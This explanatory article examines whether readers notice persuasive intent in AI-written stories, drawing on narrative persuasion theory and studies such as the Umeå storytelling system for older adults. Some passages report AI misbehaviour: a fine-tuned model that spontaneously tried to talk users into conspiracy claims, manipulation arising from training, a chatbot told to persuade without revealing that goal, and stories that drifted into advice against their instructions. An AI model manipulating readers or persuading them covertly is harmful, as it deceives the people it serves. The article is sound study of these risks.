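# Whether readers recognise persuasive intent in AI-written stories, and the risk of undisclosed persuasion

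## What it means to recognise that a story is meant to persuade

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a written instruction called a prompt. The prompt can ask for a story and specify the effect it should have on the reader. Suppose a health service asks a model to write a short story that will make a retired reader take up daily walks. The model returns 600 words about a widower who at first gets no further than the end of his road and by autumn knows every dog in the park. A 72-year-old woman reads the story in a newsletter. When asked what it is for, she calls it "a nice reflection on ageing" and doesn't mention that it is meant to persuade readers to walk.

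The woman is right that the story may prompt reflection, but her answer leaves out the health service's aim, which was to get her to walk. A text has persuasive intent if whoever commissioned it, or gave the instructions for it, aimed to change what its reader believes or does. Perceived purpose is what the reader says the text is for. Intent recognition is a reader's correct judgement that someone made the text to persuade, and the woman has given no sign of it. *Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) classifies the intents that readers may see in Reddit stories, including arguing a point, entertaining, making sense of events and conveying a similar experience. A single story can have more than one of these purposes, so "reflection" is wrong only when a reader gives it as the story's sole purpose.

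The newsletter is invented, but similar systems exist. Baskar, Kilic and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden describe one in *Towards collaborative planning for health promotion through person-tailored storytelling and argumentation*. It writes stories for older adults from a log of their activities. Their test user is a fictional 70-year-old named Lars, who gives long forest walks the top rating for both fun and importance but takes only one a week. In their design, a language model turns an argument (a little drizzle is no serious obstacle, and Lars enjoys walking, so he should go) into a story. The plainer stories cited Lars's own ratings as reasons, while the more imaginative ones masked the argument with details such as crimson autumn leaves. The two occupational therapy researchers who read the stories sometimes disagreed about a story's purpose.

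Health researchers have also tested shorter texts with the same aim. In *Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity* (Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 630 adults aged 40 and over sorted AI-written text messages that encouraged exercise. They marked only 4.9% of the messages as culturally insensitive and 6.1% as having other problems. Fiction is also a common use of language models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, 2026) found some form of it in more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations, though heavy users accounted for much of it.

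### Four separate questions

Four questions about the newsletter story are easy to confuse: whether an AI wrote it, whether someone meant it to persuade, whether it changed the reader, and whether anyone told the reader about its origin or purpose. If the woman does start walking, and the newsletter printed the story without comment, the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. Any one of these answers could have been different without changing the other three.

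A nurse could have written the same 600 words with the same aim. An editor who needed copy could have asked the model for any story about an old man and a park, without any health aim, and the woman might still have taken up walking. She might have enjoyed the health service's story without taking up walking. Or the newsletter could have stated the story's origin and aim above it, and she could have read that and still gone for her walk.

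The editor's version shows why intent and effect need separate names. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) pointed out that a rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them, because there is no intent behind it. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of research made public up to October 2025, likewise define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. This definition includes failed attempts but not accidental influence.

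People can also change their minds whether or not they know that an AI is the author. Noels and colleagues report an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which roughly 94% of the people who read political messages by a language model thought a human had written them, and the messages shifted opinion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. In every group, 98 to 99% knew that it was an AI, and support for the policy still rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw no notice. Both studies used arguments, not stories, and they do not prove that knowing the author makes no difference.

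A notice may say only that a text or conversation partner is AI (an AI label), or it may say what the text or system is meant to make its audience believe or do (an intent disclosure). Labelling the walking story "AI-generated" would not disclose the health service's aim. Readers may also be wrong about whether an AI wrote a text, or about whether they were told. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers of AI-written stories about a civic issue differed over whether an AI had written them, and some were surprised when the researchers told them at the end that one had. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5% of participants who saw no label later remembered one.

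### Whose intent

Fogg held that machines have no intentions and can only inherit them from people, in three ways. For example, a firm may build a story app to get pensioners moving, a son may install it on his mother's tablet for that reason, or the mother may install it herself because she wants a push. Lars is like the mother who installs it herself, since one of the prompts that the Umeå team wrote for users like him begins "Dear Coach, please, try to convince me". Unlike the woman with the newsletter, both asked to be persuaded, and someone who asks knows the purpose before the first line.

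A company that runs a story service can pursue its own aims through standing instructions that the user never sees. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had such an instruction, which told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not reveal that goal. A user with no wish to persuade or be persuaded could therefore ask for a bedtime story and receive one that serves the company's purpose.

Models can also try to persuade readers of things that nobody chose to promote. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe two ways this could happen. A model may imitate manipulative passages in the human text it learns from, or its training may reward approval, clicks or viewing time gained through manipulation. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, gave a small model extra training on truthful arguments about harmless topics, then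 tested it on simulated users without any instruction to persuade. Its rate of attempts to talk users into conspiracy claims rose from 23% to 59%. The study did not measure whether anyone would have believed them.

Persuasive techniques also appear in everyday advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated ordinary conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63.4% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. However, their list of techniques includes logical appeals and encouragement, and advice usually contains at least one of these. The count therefore helps describe how models write but provides little evidence of any aim behind the writing.

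Researchers have not settled whether a tendency that nobody chose counts as "intent". Carroll and colleagues would say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that researchers disagree on how to establish this, and that designers remain responsible for safety either way. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers a looser test, which allows people to attribute an intention to an AI based on its designers, its product, its user or just its foreseeable effects.

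The aims of the prompt writer and the deploying company matter most for studying readers because they leave a record. A researcher who has the health service's prompt can mark the woman's answer right or wrong, but there is no record to check it against for a tendency that no one chose. A health service can also print its aim above the story, and a law can require it to, but neither is possible for a tendency that no one knows about.

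### How an experiment measures persuasion

Asking readers whether the walking story was convincing would not show whether it changed them, because people can rate a message as persuasive and still keep their own opinion. Noels and colleagues therefore treat such ratings as indirect evidence and look for a measured change instead.

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 retired people each rate, from 0 to 100, how worthwhile a daily walk would be. A computer then randomly assigns half of them to read the walking story and the other half, the control group, to read a story of the same length about a lighthouse keeper. Everyone then answers the same question again. The method depends on random assignment because, apart from chance differences, it makes the two groups alike in everything else that might affect their answers, such as bad knees, a fondness for fiction or owning a dog.

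Suppose both groups start at an average of 52. Afterwards the walking-story group averages 61 and the control group 54. The control group's 2-point rise comes from something other than the story, perhaps from having to think about walks at all. Subtracting it from the walking-story group's 9-point rise leaves an effect of 7 points.

Whether 7 points is a large effect depends on how much people's scores already differ. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. If the standard deviation here is 20 points, the effect is 7 divided by 20, or 0.35 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 64% of it. Researchers can use standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr,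 for instance, equate 3.7 points on their scale with 0.15 standard deviations.

Chance differences between the groups also make the result uncertain. With 100 people in each group, comparing only the final scores would give a 95% confidence interval, the usual range for this uncertainty, of about 1.5 to 12.5 points. Adjusting for each person's starting score narrows that range, because much of the variation in scores existed before anyone started reading.

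Real studies follow the same plan on a larger scale. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their stance on political propositions before and after reading short paragraphs. One of the paragraphs was an off-topic control text on a subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

The choice of control can considerably change the measured effect. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story with an AI about their own lives after cuts to science funding. The risk then felt 0.36 standard deviations closer to them than to people who had read a human-written story in support of science, and 0.80 closer than to people who had used the same AI to write about something unrelated. The smaller figure measures how much the AI method adds to an ordinary persuasive story, and the larger one measures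 its effect compared with no persuasive message.

What a study measures matters just as much. In the same experiment, support for science funding rose by only 0.10 standard deviations relative to the unrelated writing, a difference that could be due to chance. A story can make a risk feel close without changing what readers want done about it, and a retired reader can come to think well of walking without going for a walk. Noels and colleagues found that most studies measure attitudes straight after reading and never contact the participants again.

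### What different kinds of evidence can show

An experiment like the one with 200 retired people measures a story's effect on readers. To find out whether readers recognised that the story was meant to persuade, researchers also have to ask them. They need to do so carefully, because Carroll and colleagues warn that asking about influence can itself make people more likely to say yes.

There are theoretical reasons to expect that readers will have trouble recognising a story's persuasive purpose. Absorption in the plot (transportation) may leave them little attention for the teller's motives, and they may not think of what they know about persuaders' tactics (persuasion knowledge). Theory alone cannot establish how often this happens. Studies in which researchers ask readers what a story is for most closely resemble the case of the woman and her newsletter, but they do not show whether noticing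 the aim would have changed the story's effect. To test that, researchers have to randomly vary what readers learn about the text. Most experiments of this type have used arguments or chatbots, so their results may not apply to stories.

Observation outside the laboratory has the advantage of real stakes. *ARGUS* (2026) examined ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and found that more story-like writing was associated with greater success. But people there were not randomly assigned to tell stories, so stories may not explain the success. Skilled persuaders may tell more stories, or stories may suit the topics on which people change their minds most easily. Known cases of covert AI persuasion establish that someone did it and how, but usually not how many people it persuaded. Surveys record when people say they want to be told about AI use,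 which may differ from how they respond to a notice when they see one.

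## Theory: why a story may hide its purpose better than an argument

If the health service had printed a leaflet headed "Five reasons to walk every day" instead of the story about the widower, the 72-year-old woman would hardly have called it a reflection on ageing. Psychologists and communication researchers have several explanations for why she might miss a persuasive purpose in a story that she would see at once in a leaflet. They developed these explanations for stories by human writers, including many television dramas, so the implications for AI-written stories are still predictions.

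### How people recognise persuasion and resist it

Much of this work starts from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a model of how consumers deal with advertising and selling. Over time, people learn what persuaders tend to want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. They use this knowledge when they realise someone is trying to persuade them.

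When the woman reads the leaflet, she first notices a tactic, which is a list of reasons leading up to a recommendation. She then infers a motive, that the health service wants her to walk. This changes the meaning of what she has read, and "walking is a pleasure at any age" now seems like a selling point rather than a remark. Then she chooses a response. She may throw the leaflet away, ask her doctor, or agree with the health service and start walking. In this model, coping with persuasion can include going along with it, because the reader has goals of her own and the advice may serve them.

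If a reader notices no tactic, she has no reason to ask about a motive, and the rest of the sequence doesn't happen. Noticing also takes mental effort. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a summary of consumer research, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Advertising experiments in *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who concentrate on avoiding losses with people who concentrate on making gains. The two groups rated brands differently only when signs of manipulation were present but not obvious, and a prompt to be suspicious removed that difference.

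Recognising a motive can also provoke resentment. In Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, people value their freedom to decide for themselves and want to reassert it when they sense someone trying to restrict it. They may become irritated, reject the message or do the opposite. Reactance differs from counterarguing, which means objecting to the content. The woman could calmly doubt that walking would help her knees, or agree with all five reasons and still resent the lecture.

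### What a story might change

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that stories persuade through transportation, the state in which a reader's attention, imagery and feelings all centre on the plot. Appel and Richter explain in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007) that absorbed readers judge what they read by the standards of the story's world and are unlikely to make the deliberate effort needed to reject a claim. In Green and Brock's studies, more absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and picked out fewer false notes in it. On this theory, persuasion should rise with absorption, whether or not the reader likes to think things through.

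Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, extended a general theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, to entertainment with a message in it. According to that model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986, persuasion lasts when people are both motivated and able to think a message through. Slater and Rouner argued that absorption in the plot and identification with a character (taking on that character's feelings and goals) leave the audience less willing and less able to argue back. A reader who has taken on the widower's view of the park would have to stop following the story to object that her own knees are worse than his. The account depends on this drop in counterarguing, so it fails if absorbed readers raise as many objections as readers of a leaflet.

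Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) keeps this mechanism and adds other kinds of resistance, including reactance. A viewer who takes a programme for entertainment feels no pressure from it and so has nothing to react against. Viewers can also come to regard a character almost as a friend, which researchers call parasocial interaction, and the character's example then feels less like an order. People who think a danger doesn't apply to them may start to feel at risk if they identify with a character who comes to harm.

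Of these accounts, only Moyer-Gusé's includes the reader's perception of a story's purpose as a step in the causal process. The models' predictions therefore differ for a reader who is absorbed in a story and also knows its purpose. On Slater and Rouner's account, the story should still persuade her as long as absorption limits her objections. On Moyer-Gusé's, knowing the purpose should arouse some reactance and weaken the effect. The two accounts are hard to separate in practice because knowing the purpose might also make her less absorbed.

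If readers miss a story's point, it is also hard to see how the story could persuade them. A story about a widower is unlikely to persuade anyone to walk unless the reader connects it with walking. In *Exploring Subtext Processing in Narrative Persuasion*, Cohen sought to expand existing models to cover how audiences process this persuasive subtext. A reader may well learn from the story that walking did the widower good without asking whether anyone wanted her to learn it.

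### Measuring perceived intent

Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010), in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, tested both resistance models on 367 American undergraduates, 77% of them women. They randomly assigned each student to watch one of two half-hour programmes about teenage pregnancy. One was an episode of the teen drama *The OC*, in which Ryan learns that his former girlfriend Theresa is pregnant and that he is probably the father. The other was a news feature about real teenage parents, which a campaign against teenage pregnancy had made for schools. A separate group of students had confirmed beforehand that the two programmes had the same main message and were equally interesting.

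Afterwards the students rated their programme on a scale from 1 (designed to entertain) to 7 (designed to persuade). The drama averaged 2.75 and the news feature 6.29, a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations, which is very large for this field.

However, *The OC* was a commercial series, so students who said it was meant to entertain were probably right, whereas the woman with the newsletter had missed a real aim. The scale also put entertainment and persuasion at opposite ends, so students couldn't say that a programme did both. The result shows that viewers see less persuasive intent in a drama than in a news feature with the same message, but not that they overlook intent when it is there.

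Surprisingly, the drama's viewers were barely more absorbed than the news feature's (3.38 against 3.27 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance). Among the drama's viewers, identification with the characters was associated with less counterarguing, as both models predict, but absorption was associated with more. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that the most absorbed viewers may have argued with Ryan and Theresa as if they were real people. Viewers reported whether they had disagreed with what they saw, but not whether they disagreed with the message or with a character's choices. Counterarguing also did not reliably predict whether viewers intended to use birth control, although Slater and Rouner's account requires it to.

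The results for reactance were closer to the prediction. Drama viewers who saw more persuasive intent felt more pressure from the programme, and those who felt more pressure had weaker intentions to use birth control. Both links were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.17 and −0.16. Their product is about −0.03, so a viewer one standard deviation higher in perceived intent would have intentions only about 0.03 standard deviations weaker through reactance.

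Viewers of the news feature reported more reactance overall, but their reactance did not depend on how much persuasive intent they saw. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that people may resent a purpose they discover behind entertainment more than one that is open from the start. If so, a persuader who hides an aim in a story risks a worse reaction from readers who notice it. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers assigned the programmes at random but could not assign what each viewer noticed.

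### Noticing the purpose and being persuaded anyway

One result in the same data fits poorly with the idea that stories work by hiding their purpose. Among the drama's viewers, perceived persuasive intent was almost uncorrelated with intentions to use birth control, both straight after the programme (−0.02) and two weeks later (−0.003). Viewers who saw more persuasive intent were slightly more absorbed (0.14) and identified more with the characters (0.21). Two weeks later they also rated the risks of unprotected sex higher (0.22). Perhaps attentive viewers both follow the plot closely and notice its purpose.

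The drama's overall effect was modest. Women's intentions rose by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale immediately after the episode, but the rise did not last, and men's intentions fell.

Experiments with warnings come closer to a causal test. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar gave 186 people either an unrelated control story or a story introduced as non-fiction, fiction or fake. They defined a fake as a story about events that never happened, although its author at some point claimed they had. Readers' beliefs moved towards the story's under all three introductions, but the fake label weakened the effect somewhat. Further analysis suggested that the story persuaded more as fiction than as a fake because readers became more absorbed in it. It also suggested that the gap in persuasion between non-fiction and fake was wider among people who enjoy effortful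 thinking. Green and Brock had earlier introduced a story as fiction or as a dream and found no change in absorption or belief.

All these labels concern whether the events are true and leave out the author's aim. The woman wouldn't learn from a note that the widower never existed that the health service wants her to walk. Still, readers in these experiments had good reason to be wary, and the story influenced them anyway.

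### How much stories persuade

Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviours*. They found that exposure to a story correlated at 0.17 with beliefs that agree with it, across 7,376 people. The correlations were 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five results and 978 people. With groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences between groups of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations. Whether a story was fictional made no consistent difference.

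These figures mostly compare a story with no message or an unrelated one. The advantage over an argument or an information leaflet is smaller and less certain. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, estimated it at 0.14 standard deviations immediately after exposure, based on 14 studies. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, estimated it at 0.23 in experiments with film, television and radio, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so there may be no advantage. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 earlier reviews and found an overall advantage for stories, but the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics.

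The reviews conflict on the persuasive effect of written stories, the kind that language models produce. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker estimated a larger effect for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08), though that difference could be due to chance.

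Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories designed to change an audience with stories made mainly to entertain. The effects were almost identical, at 0.233 and 0.241 standard deviations. If audiences usually detected and resisted the purpose of a designed story, the designed stories should have had smaller effects. But researchers tended to test the designed stories in the field, where effects are smaller, and on different topics, so the match may be a coincidence.

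A story could therefore conceal its aim much better than an argument but persuade only slightly more. Concealment may matter more earlier, when people decide what to read. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be drawing in people who would avoid an open appeal, though none of the experiments they analysed tested this against a non-narrative message.

### Whether the effect grows with time

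General theories of persuasion imply that a story's influence should fade quickly, because readers following a plot think little about its claims and so don't form the reasons that would sustain a new belief. Appel and Richter expected the opposite, based on transportation theory. They gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated story, then measured their beliefs immediately or two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on the group tested immediately and a larger one on the group tested after two weeks.

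Psychologists call such a rise an absolute sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message because they remember a reason to distrust it, such as that it came from a novel. Later they remember the claim but forget its source. Appel and Richter's readers were also less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty had recovered two weeks later.

Moyer-Gusé and Nabi found a similar pattern in one of their measures. The link between identification with Ryan and Theresa and a greater sense of personal risk was weak immediately after the episode (0.14) and could have been due to chance, but identification predicted a greater sense of risk two weeks later (0.26).

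Larger reviews give little support to the idea that the effects of stories generally grow over time. The 14 studies in Oschatz and Marker's analysis measured people both immediately after exposure and between one and 180 days later. The advantage of stories over other messages was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, which was not a significant change. If story effects grew while those of arguments faded, that gap should have widened. Rahmani and colleagues found that effects shrank in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late, although some were still detectable more than a year after exposure. Appel and Richter's result may hold for false facts that readers pick up from fiction, but it is a poor basis for expecting the effect of a story about walking to grow over two weeks.

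### Predictions for AI-written stories

None of these mechanisms depends on who or what wrote the story, so researchers can test them on AI-written stories. Readers should recognise persuasive intent less often in these stories than in AI-written arguments with the same aim. The prompt states the story's purpose, which gives researchers a correct answer that the experiment with *The OC* lacked, but their question has to let readers name more than one purpose. Recognition should also vary between stories. For example, readers should recognise the purpose of the Umeå team's plainer stories for Lars more easily than that of the more imaginative ones.

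Readers should also counterargue less with the story than with the argument. The evidence from human-written stories is weakest for this prediction, partly because of how researchers have measured counterarguing. A better test would ask readers to list their objections and separate doubts about daily walks from impatience with the widower. It would also need to check whether readers with fewer objections changed their minds more.

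Finally, the story should persuade less once readers know its purpose. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's figures suggest a small reduction, but their viewers had guessed at a purpose themselves, and telling people explicitly might provoke a stronger reaction. To find out, researchers could give some readers the story with a disclosure of its intent and others the story alone, then question both groups immediately and again some weeks later. If people forget the disclosure sooner than the story, as the explanation of the sleeper effect implies, a disclosure that works at first could stop working within two weeks.

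## Studies that ask readers what an AI-written story is for

The team at Umeå University has asked readers about AI-written stories with a documented purpose. It asked two experts in 2025 and a larger group, including 55 older adults, in 2026. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from those 55 people.

### From activity log to story

The Umeå system bases each story on a log of the user's activities. For each activity, the user enters how important and enjoyable it is, how often they do it, with whom, and why. Lars, the team's fictional test user, visits his grandchildren every other week for family bonding and cooks dinner every day because it has to be done.

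The system then responds to one of five fixed requests, which Baskar and colleagues wrote to cover four types of dialogue described by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. In an information-seeking dialogue, someone asks for facts, such as whether Lars did anything social last week. In an inquiry, people work out together whether a claim holds, such as whether he did anything important. In deliberation, they decide what to do, for example to make next week more restful. In persuasion, someone argues for a change of attitude.

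Before writing a story, the system draws up an argument plan with a conclusion, premises and a pattern of reasoning that connects them. One plan for Lars has the premise that he enjoys forest walks and finds them beneficial, and the conclusion that they support his well-being. The reasoning that connects the two is that Lars is in a position to know. For each of the five requests, the language model uses the plan and the log to write a plain story and a more imaginative one, which makes ten stories per user.

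The two occupational therapy researchers each logged a week of activities, read their ten stories one at a time and picked the dialogue type from a list. Motivational language made some persuasive stories easy to identify, while others were ambiguous. Baskar and colleagues do not report how often the two researchers chose correctly. Only one of the five requests was for persuasion, so they judged at most four persuasive stories between them.

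### What 55 older adults said they gained

Baskar, Kaelin and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults*, tried a later version of the system on 11 domain experts, revised it, and then tested it on 55 older adults. About half of them were native English speakers from the UK, and the rest were non-native speakers from other European countries. The older adults read stories written for inquiry, deliberation or persuasion, in plain and imaginative versions. The stories were about ready-made characters like Lars and did not draw on the readers' own lives.

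After each story, readers chose statements from a list to show what they had personally gained from it. The researchers had assigned each statement to one of the three purposes. Readers could select several statements, write in their own purpose or report no purpose. Each reader judged two persuasive stories, for a total of 110 judgements. The table compares these with 110 judgements for deliberation and 110 for inquiry, after the researchers merged two sets of inquiry stories.

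| Purpose of the story | Selected the intended purpose | Selected only other purposes | Saw no clear purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 23 (21%) | 35 (32%) | 52 (47%) |
| Deliberation | 39 (35%) | 46 (42%) | 25 (23%) |
| Inquiry | 39 (35%) | 38 (35%) | 33 (30%) |

Readers selected the intended purpose least often when it was persuasion. Baskar and colleagues write that readers frequently mistook persuasive stories for reflective or inspirational ones, but give no count. According to the table, readers could have made this mistake in at most 35 of the 110 judgements, and they may have chosen another purpose in some of those 35.

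Readers most often saw no clear purpose in a persuasive story. Among judgements that named a purpose, 40% of those about persuasive stories included persuasion, compared with equivalent figures of 46% for deliberation and 51% for inquiry. Much of the gap between persuasion and the other two therefore comes from readers who saw no purpose, and less from readers who saw the wrong one.

Some of those readers may not have liked the stories. Eight of the 55 reported no purpose for any story they read, and all eight were among the 30 people who said they would not use such a system in future. These eight made 16 of the 52 judgements that a persuasive story had no clear purpose. The 30 were also less likely to find that the stories fitted their own culture and way of life.

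When the purpose was deliberation or inquiry, readers recognised it more often in plain stories (45 of 110 judgements) than in imaginative ones (33 of 110). They recognised persuasion about equally often in both (11 of 55 and 12 of 55). Readers found no clear purpose in 59 judgements of plain stories and 51 of imaginative ones, although Baskar and colleagues write that this happened more often with the imaginative stories. The comparison is a weak test because the team had toned down the imaginative versions after the domain experts found them hard to follow.

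Weak arguments probably don't explain why readers recognised persuasion so rarely. Software in the system scores each story from 0 to 1 on whether its claims have stated reasons and match the character's log. The plain persuasive stories averaged 0.64 and the plain deliberation stories 0.60, yet readers of these stories recognised deliberation about twice as often as persuasion.

### What readers gain and what a story is meant to do

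The persuasion statements described effects on the readers themselves, such as changing one's mind. A reader could see that a story was pressing its hero to go for a walk and still not select such a statement, because her own mind had not changed. She had little reason to change it, since the story was about someone else's week. Baskar and colleagues give this as part of the explanation for the low recognition of persuasion.

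The opposite error is also possible. A reader who finished the story wanting to walk more could select a persuasion statement without considering whether the story was meant to have that effect. The 21% therefore mixes recognition of intent with self-reported effect, and it could be higher or lower than the share of readers who recognised the aim.

The 11 domain experts were much better at recognising persuasion. They largely identified the intended dialogue types and were most accurate on persuasion and deliberation, though Baskar and colleagues again give no counts. Several differences between the groups could explain the gap. The experts' task was to identify the type of dialogue, and they read stories based on activities they had logged themselves. Some experts complained that the stories made everyday activities sound like obligations, so the team rewrote the prompt to make the stories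 less prescriptive before the older adults saw any. That change may have removed some clues to a persuasive purpose.

The experts also noticed that some inquiry stories, which were supposed only to look back on the week, drifted into advice. Baskar and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to recommend things can override its instructions. A reader who calls such a story persuasive is wrong according to the researchers' plan but may be describing the text accurately. Somebody therefore has to check that the stories match what the researchers asked for.

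### Why a hit rate is not enough

Even with a better question, a figure like 21% would be a poor measure of readers' skill on its own. It is a hit rate, the share of persuasive stories that readers call persuasive, and interpreting it also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of other stories that readers call persuasive. Baskar and colleagues mention that readers found some deliberation stories persuasive or advisory, but don't report how many.

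Two groups of readers can have the same hit rate but differ widely in how often their "persuade" answers are right. In an invented example, each group judges 100 persuasive stories and 100 stories with no persuasive aim. Both groups answer "persuade" for 30 of the persuasive stories, a hit rate of 30%. Group A also gives that answer for 20 of the other stories, while group B does so for only 2. A "persuade" answer is therefore right in 30 cases out of 50 in group A and in 30 out of 32 in group B.

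Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell one kind of thing from another, expresses the difference as a single number called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that every story gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of being persuasive. The impressions from persuasive stories follow one bell curve and those from other stories follow another of the same width. The reader says "persuade" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

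d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.30) is −0.52, because 30% of a bell curve lies more than 0.52 standard deviations below its centre. Group A's false-alarm rate gives z(0.20) = −0.84, so its d′ is −0.52 + 0.84 = 0.32. Group B's gives z(0.02) = −2.05, so its d′ is 1.53.

A d′ of zero would mean that readers cannot tell persuasive stories from the others. If readers had to pick the persuasive story from a pair containing one of each, group A would choose correctly about 59% of the time and group B about 86%. Group B still misses 70% of the persuasive stories because it has a high threshold for calling a story persuasive. Readers may well be reluctant to say that a pleasant story is meant to persuade them, and a low hit rate can reflect either that reluctance or a failure to notice.

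The Umeå result is consistent with either pattern. If readers selected persuasion statements for 2% of the other stories, a hit rate of 21% would imply a d′ of about 1.2, which is considerable skill. If they selected them for 10% of the other stories, d′ would be about 0.5, and if they did so for 21%, it would be zero.

### When reflection is how a story persuades

*Perfectly to a Tee* (Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) may look like evidence that readers mistake persuasion for reflection. The researchers recruited 346 people aged 18 to 25, of whom 174 were paid online participants and 172 computer science students. Each chose a negative thought that often troubled them, such as a sense of having achieved less than others, and described their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read either a human-written story from an earlier mental health programme or a version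 that GPT-4 had adapted to their description. Both kinds of story showed someone making progress with the same thought and were meant to help the reader manage it.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the story had encouraged them to reflect on their own thoughts, experiences or beliefs. Online participants gave the AI-adapted stories an average of 5.31 and the human-written ones 4.71, while students gave them 4.55 and 3.96. Among online participants, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale after an AI-adapted story and by 0.26 after a human-written one. Among students it fell by 0.65 and 0.49, a difference that could be due to chance. Every group read a story, so part of each fall may come simply from writing about the problem and answering the same question twice.

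These readers had good reason to know roughly what the stories were for. The researchers did not tell them which kind of story they had been given, or that a drop in their belief would count as success. But the recruitment notice described research to develop stories that help people manage negative thoughts and emotions, and participants learned before reading that the story would show how someone might deal with a situation like theirs.

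The researchers also never asked participants what the story was for. They asked how far it encouraged reflection, but every story ended with a question for participants to reflect on and answer in writing, so high ratings partly confirm that people noticed this exercise. Another item, on how well the story communicated its "key messages or lessons", assumed that it had some. The online participants gave the AI-adapted stories an average of 6.01 out of 7 on this item, the highest of the four story qualities that the researchers reported together.

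One participant said the story had made them step back and think, "Maybe I am a little too harsh on myself." This is both reflection and the change of belief the researchers wanted. When a story persuades people by getting them to reconsider, "it made me reflect" accurately describes how it did so, and readers can say this whether or not they noticed that someone had planned that effect.

### Whether "inspire" is a wrong answer

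Answers that mention inspiration raise the same problem. If the 72-year-old woman had said that the walking story was meant to inspire older people to get out more, she would have named the health service's aim without using the word "persuade", and marking her wrong would only test her vocabulary. But if she had called it "an inspiring story", she would have described how it made her feel, and her answer would not show whether she had noticed an aim.

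In the Umeå study, inspiration for next steps counted as a sign of deliberation, so a reader who found a persuasive story inspiring in that sense got no credit for recognising its purpose. But the two purposes, persuasion and deliberation, are close. In the 2025 system, the request for persuasion was to be convinced which activities to do in the coming week, and the request for deliberation was for suggestions for that week. If persuasive intent means any aim of changing what a reader believes or does, many deliberation stories have it too.

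The counts in the table show that this objection can explain only part of the result. If all 35 judgements that selected only other purposes for a persuasive story were correct answers in different words, recognition would rise from 21% to 53%. The true figure would be lower, since some of the 35 probably concerned looking back on the past week. The remaining 47% of judgements named no purpose at all, so an overlap between categories cannot explain them.

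A more generous rule that accepts "inspire" as well as "persuade" would also have to apply to every other story. Readers often described deliberation stories as inspiring, and they may describe stories with no practical aim the same way. In the invented example, if the new rule raised group A's hit rate from 30% to 55% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 45%, the hit rate would nearly double but d′ would fall from 0.32 to 0.25. Accepting "inspire" improves the measurement only if readers use the word more for stories written to change someone than for other stories.

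*Social Story Frames*, which classifies intents in Reddit stories, shows how two reasonable sets of categories can divide persuasion differently. Mire and colleagues use one set for the overall goal of a post and another for the reason for telling the story within it. The first set classifies casual advice as providing information if the writer has no personal stake in whether readers take it. The second groups a lesson that others could apply with arguing for or against a belief. A retired man's post about how walking helped him could therefore fall outside persuasion in the first set but within the category closest to persuasion in the second.

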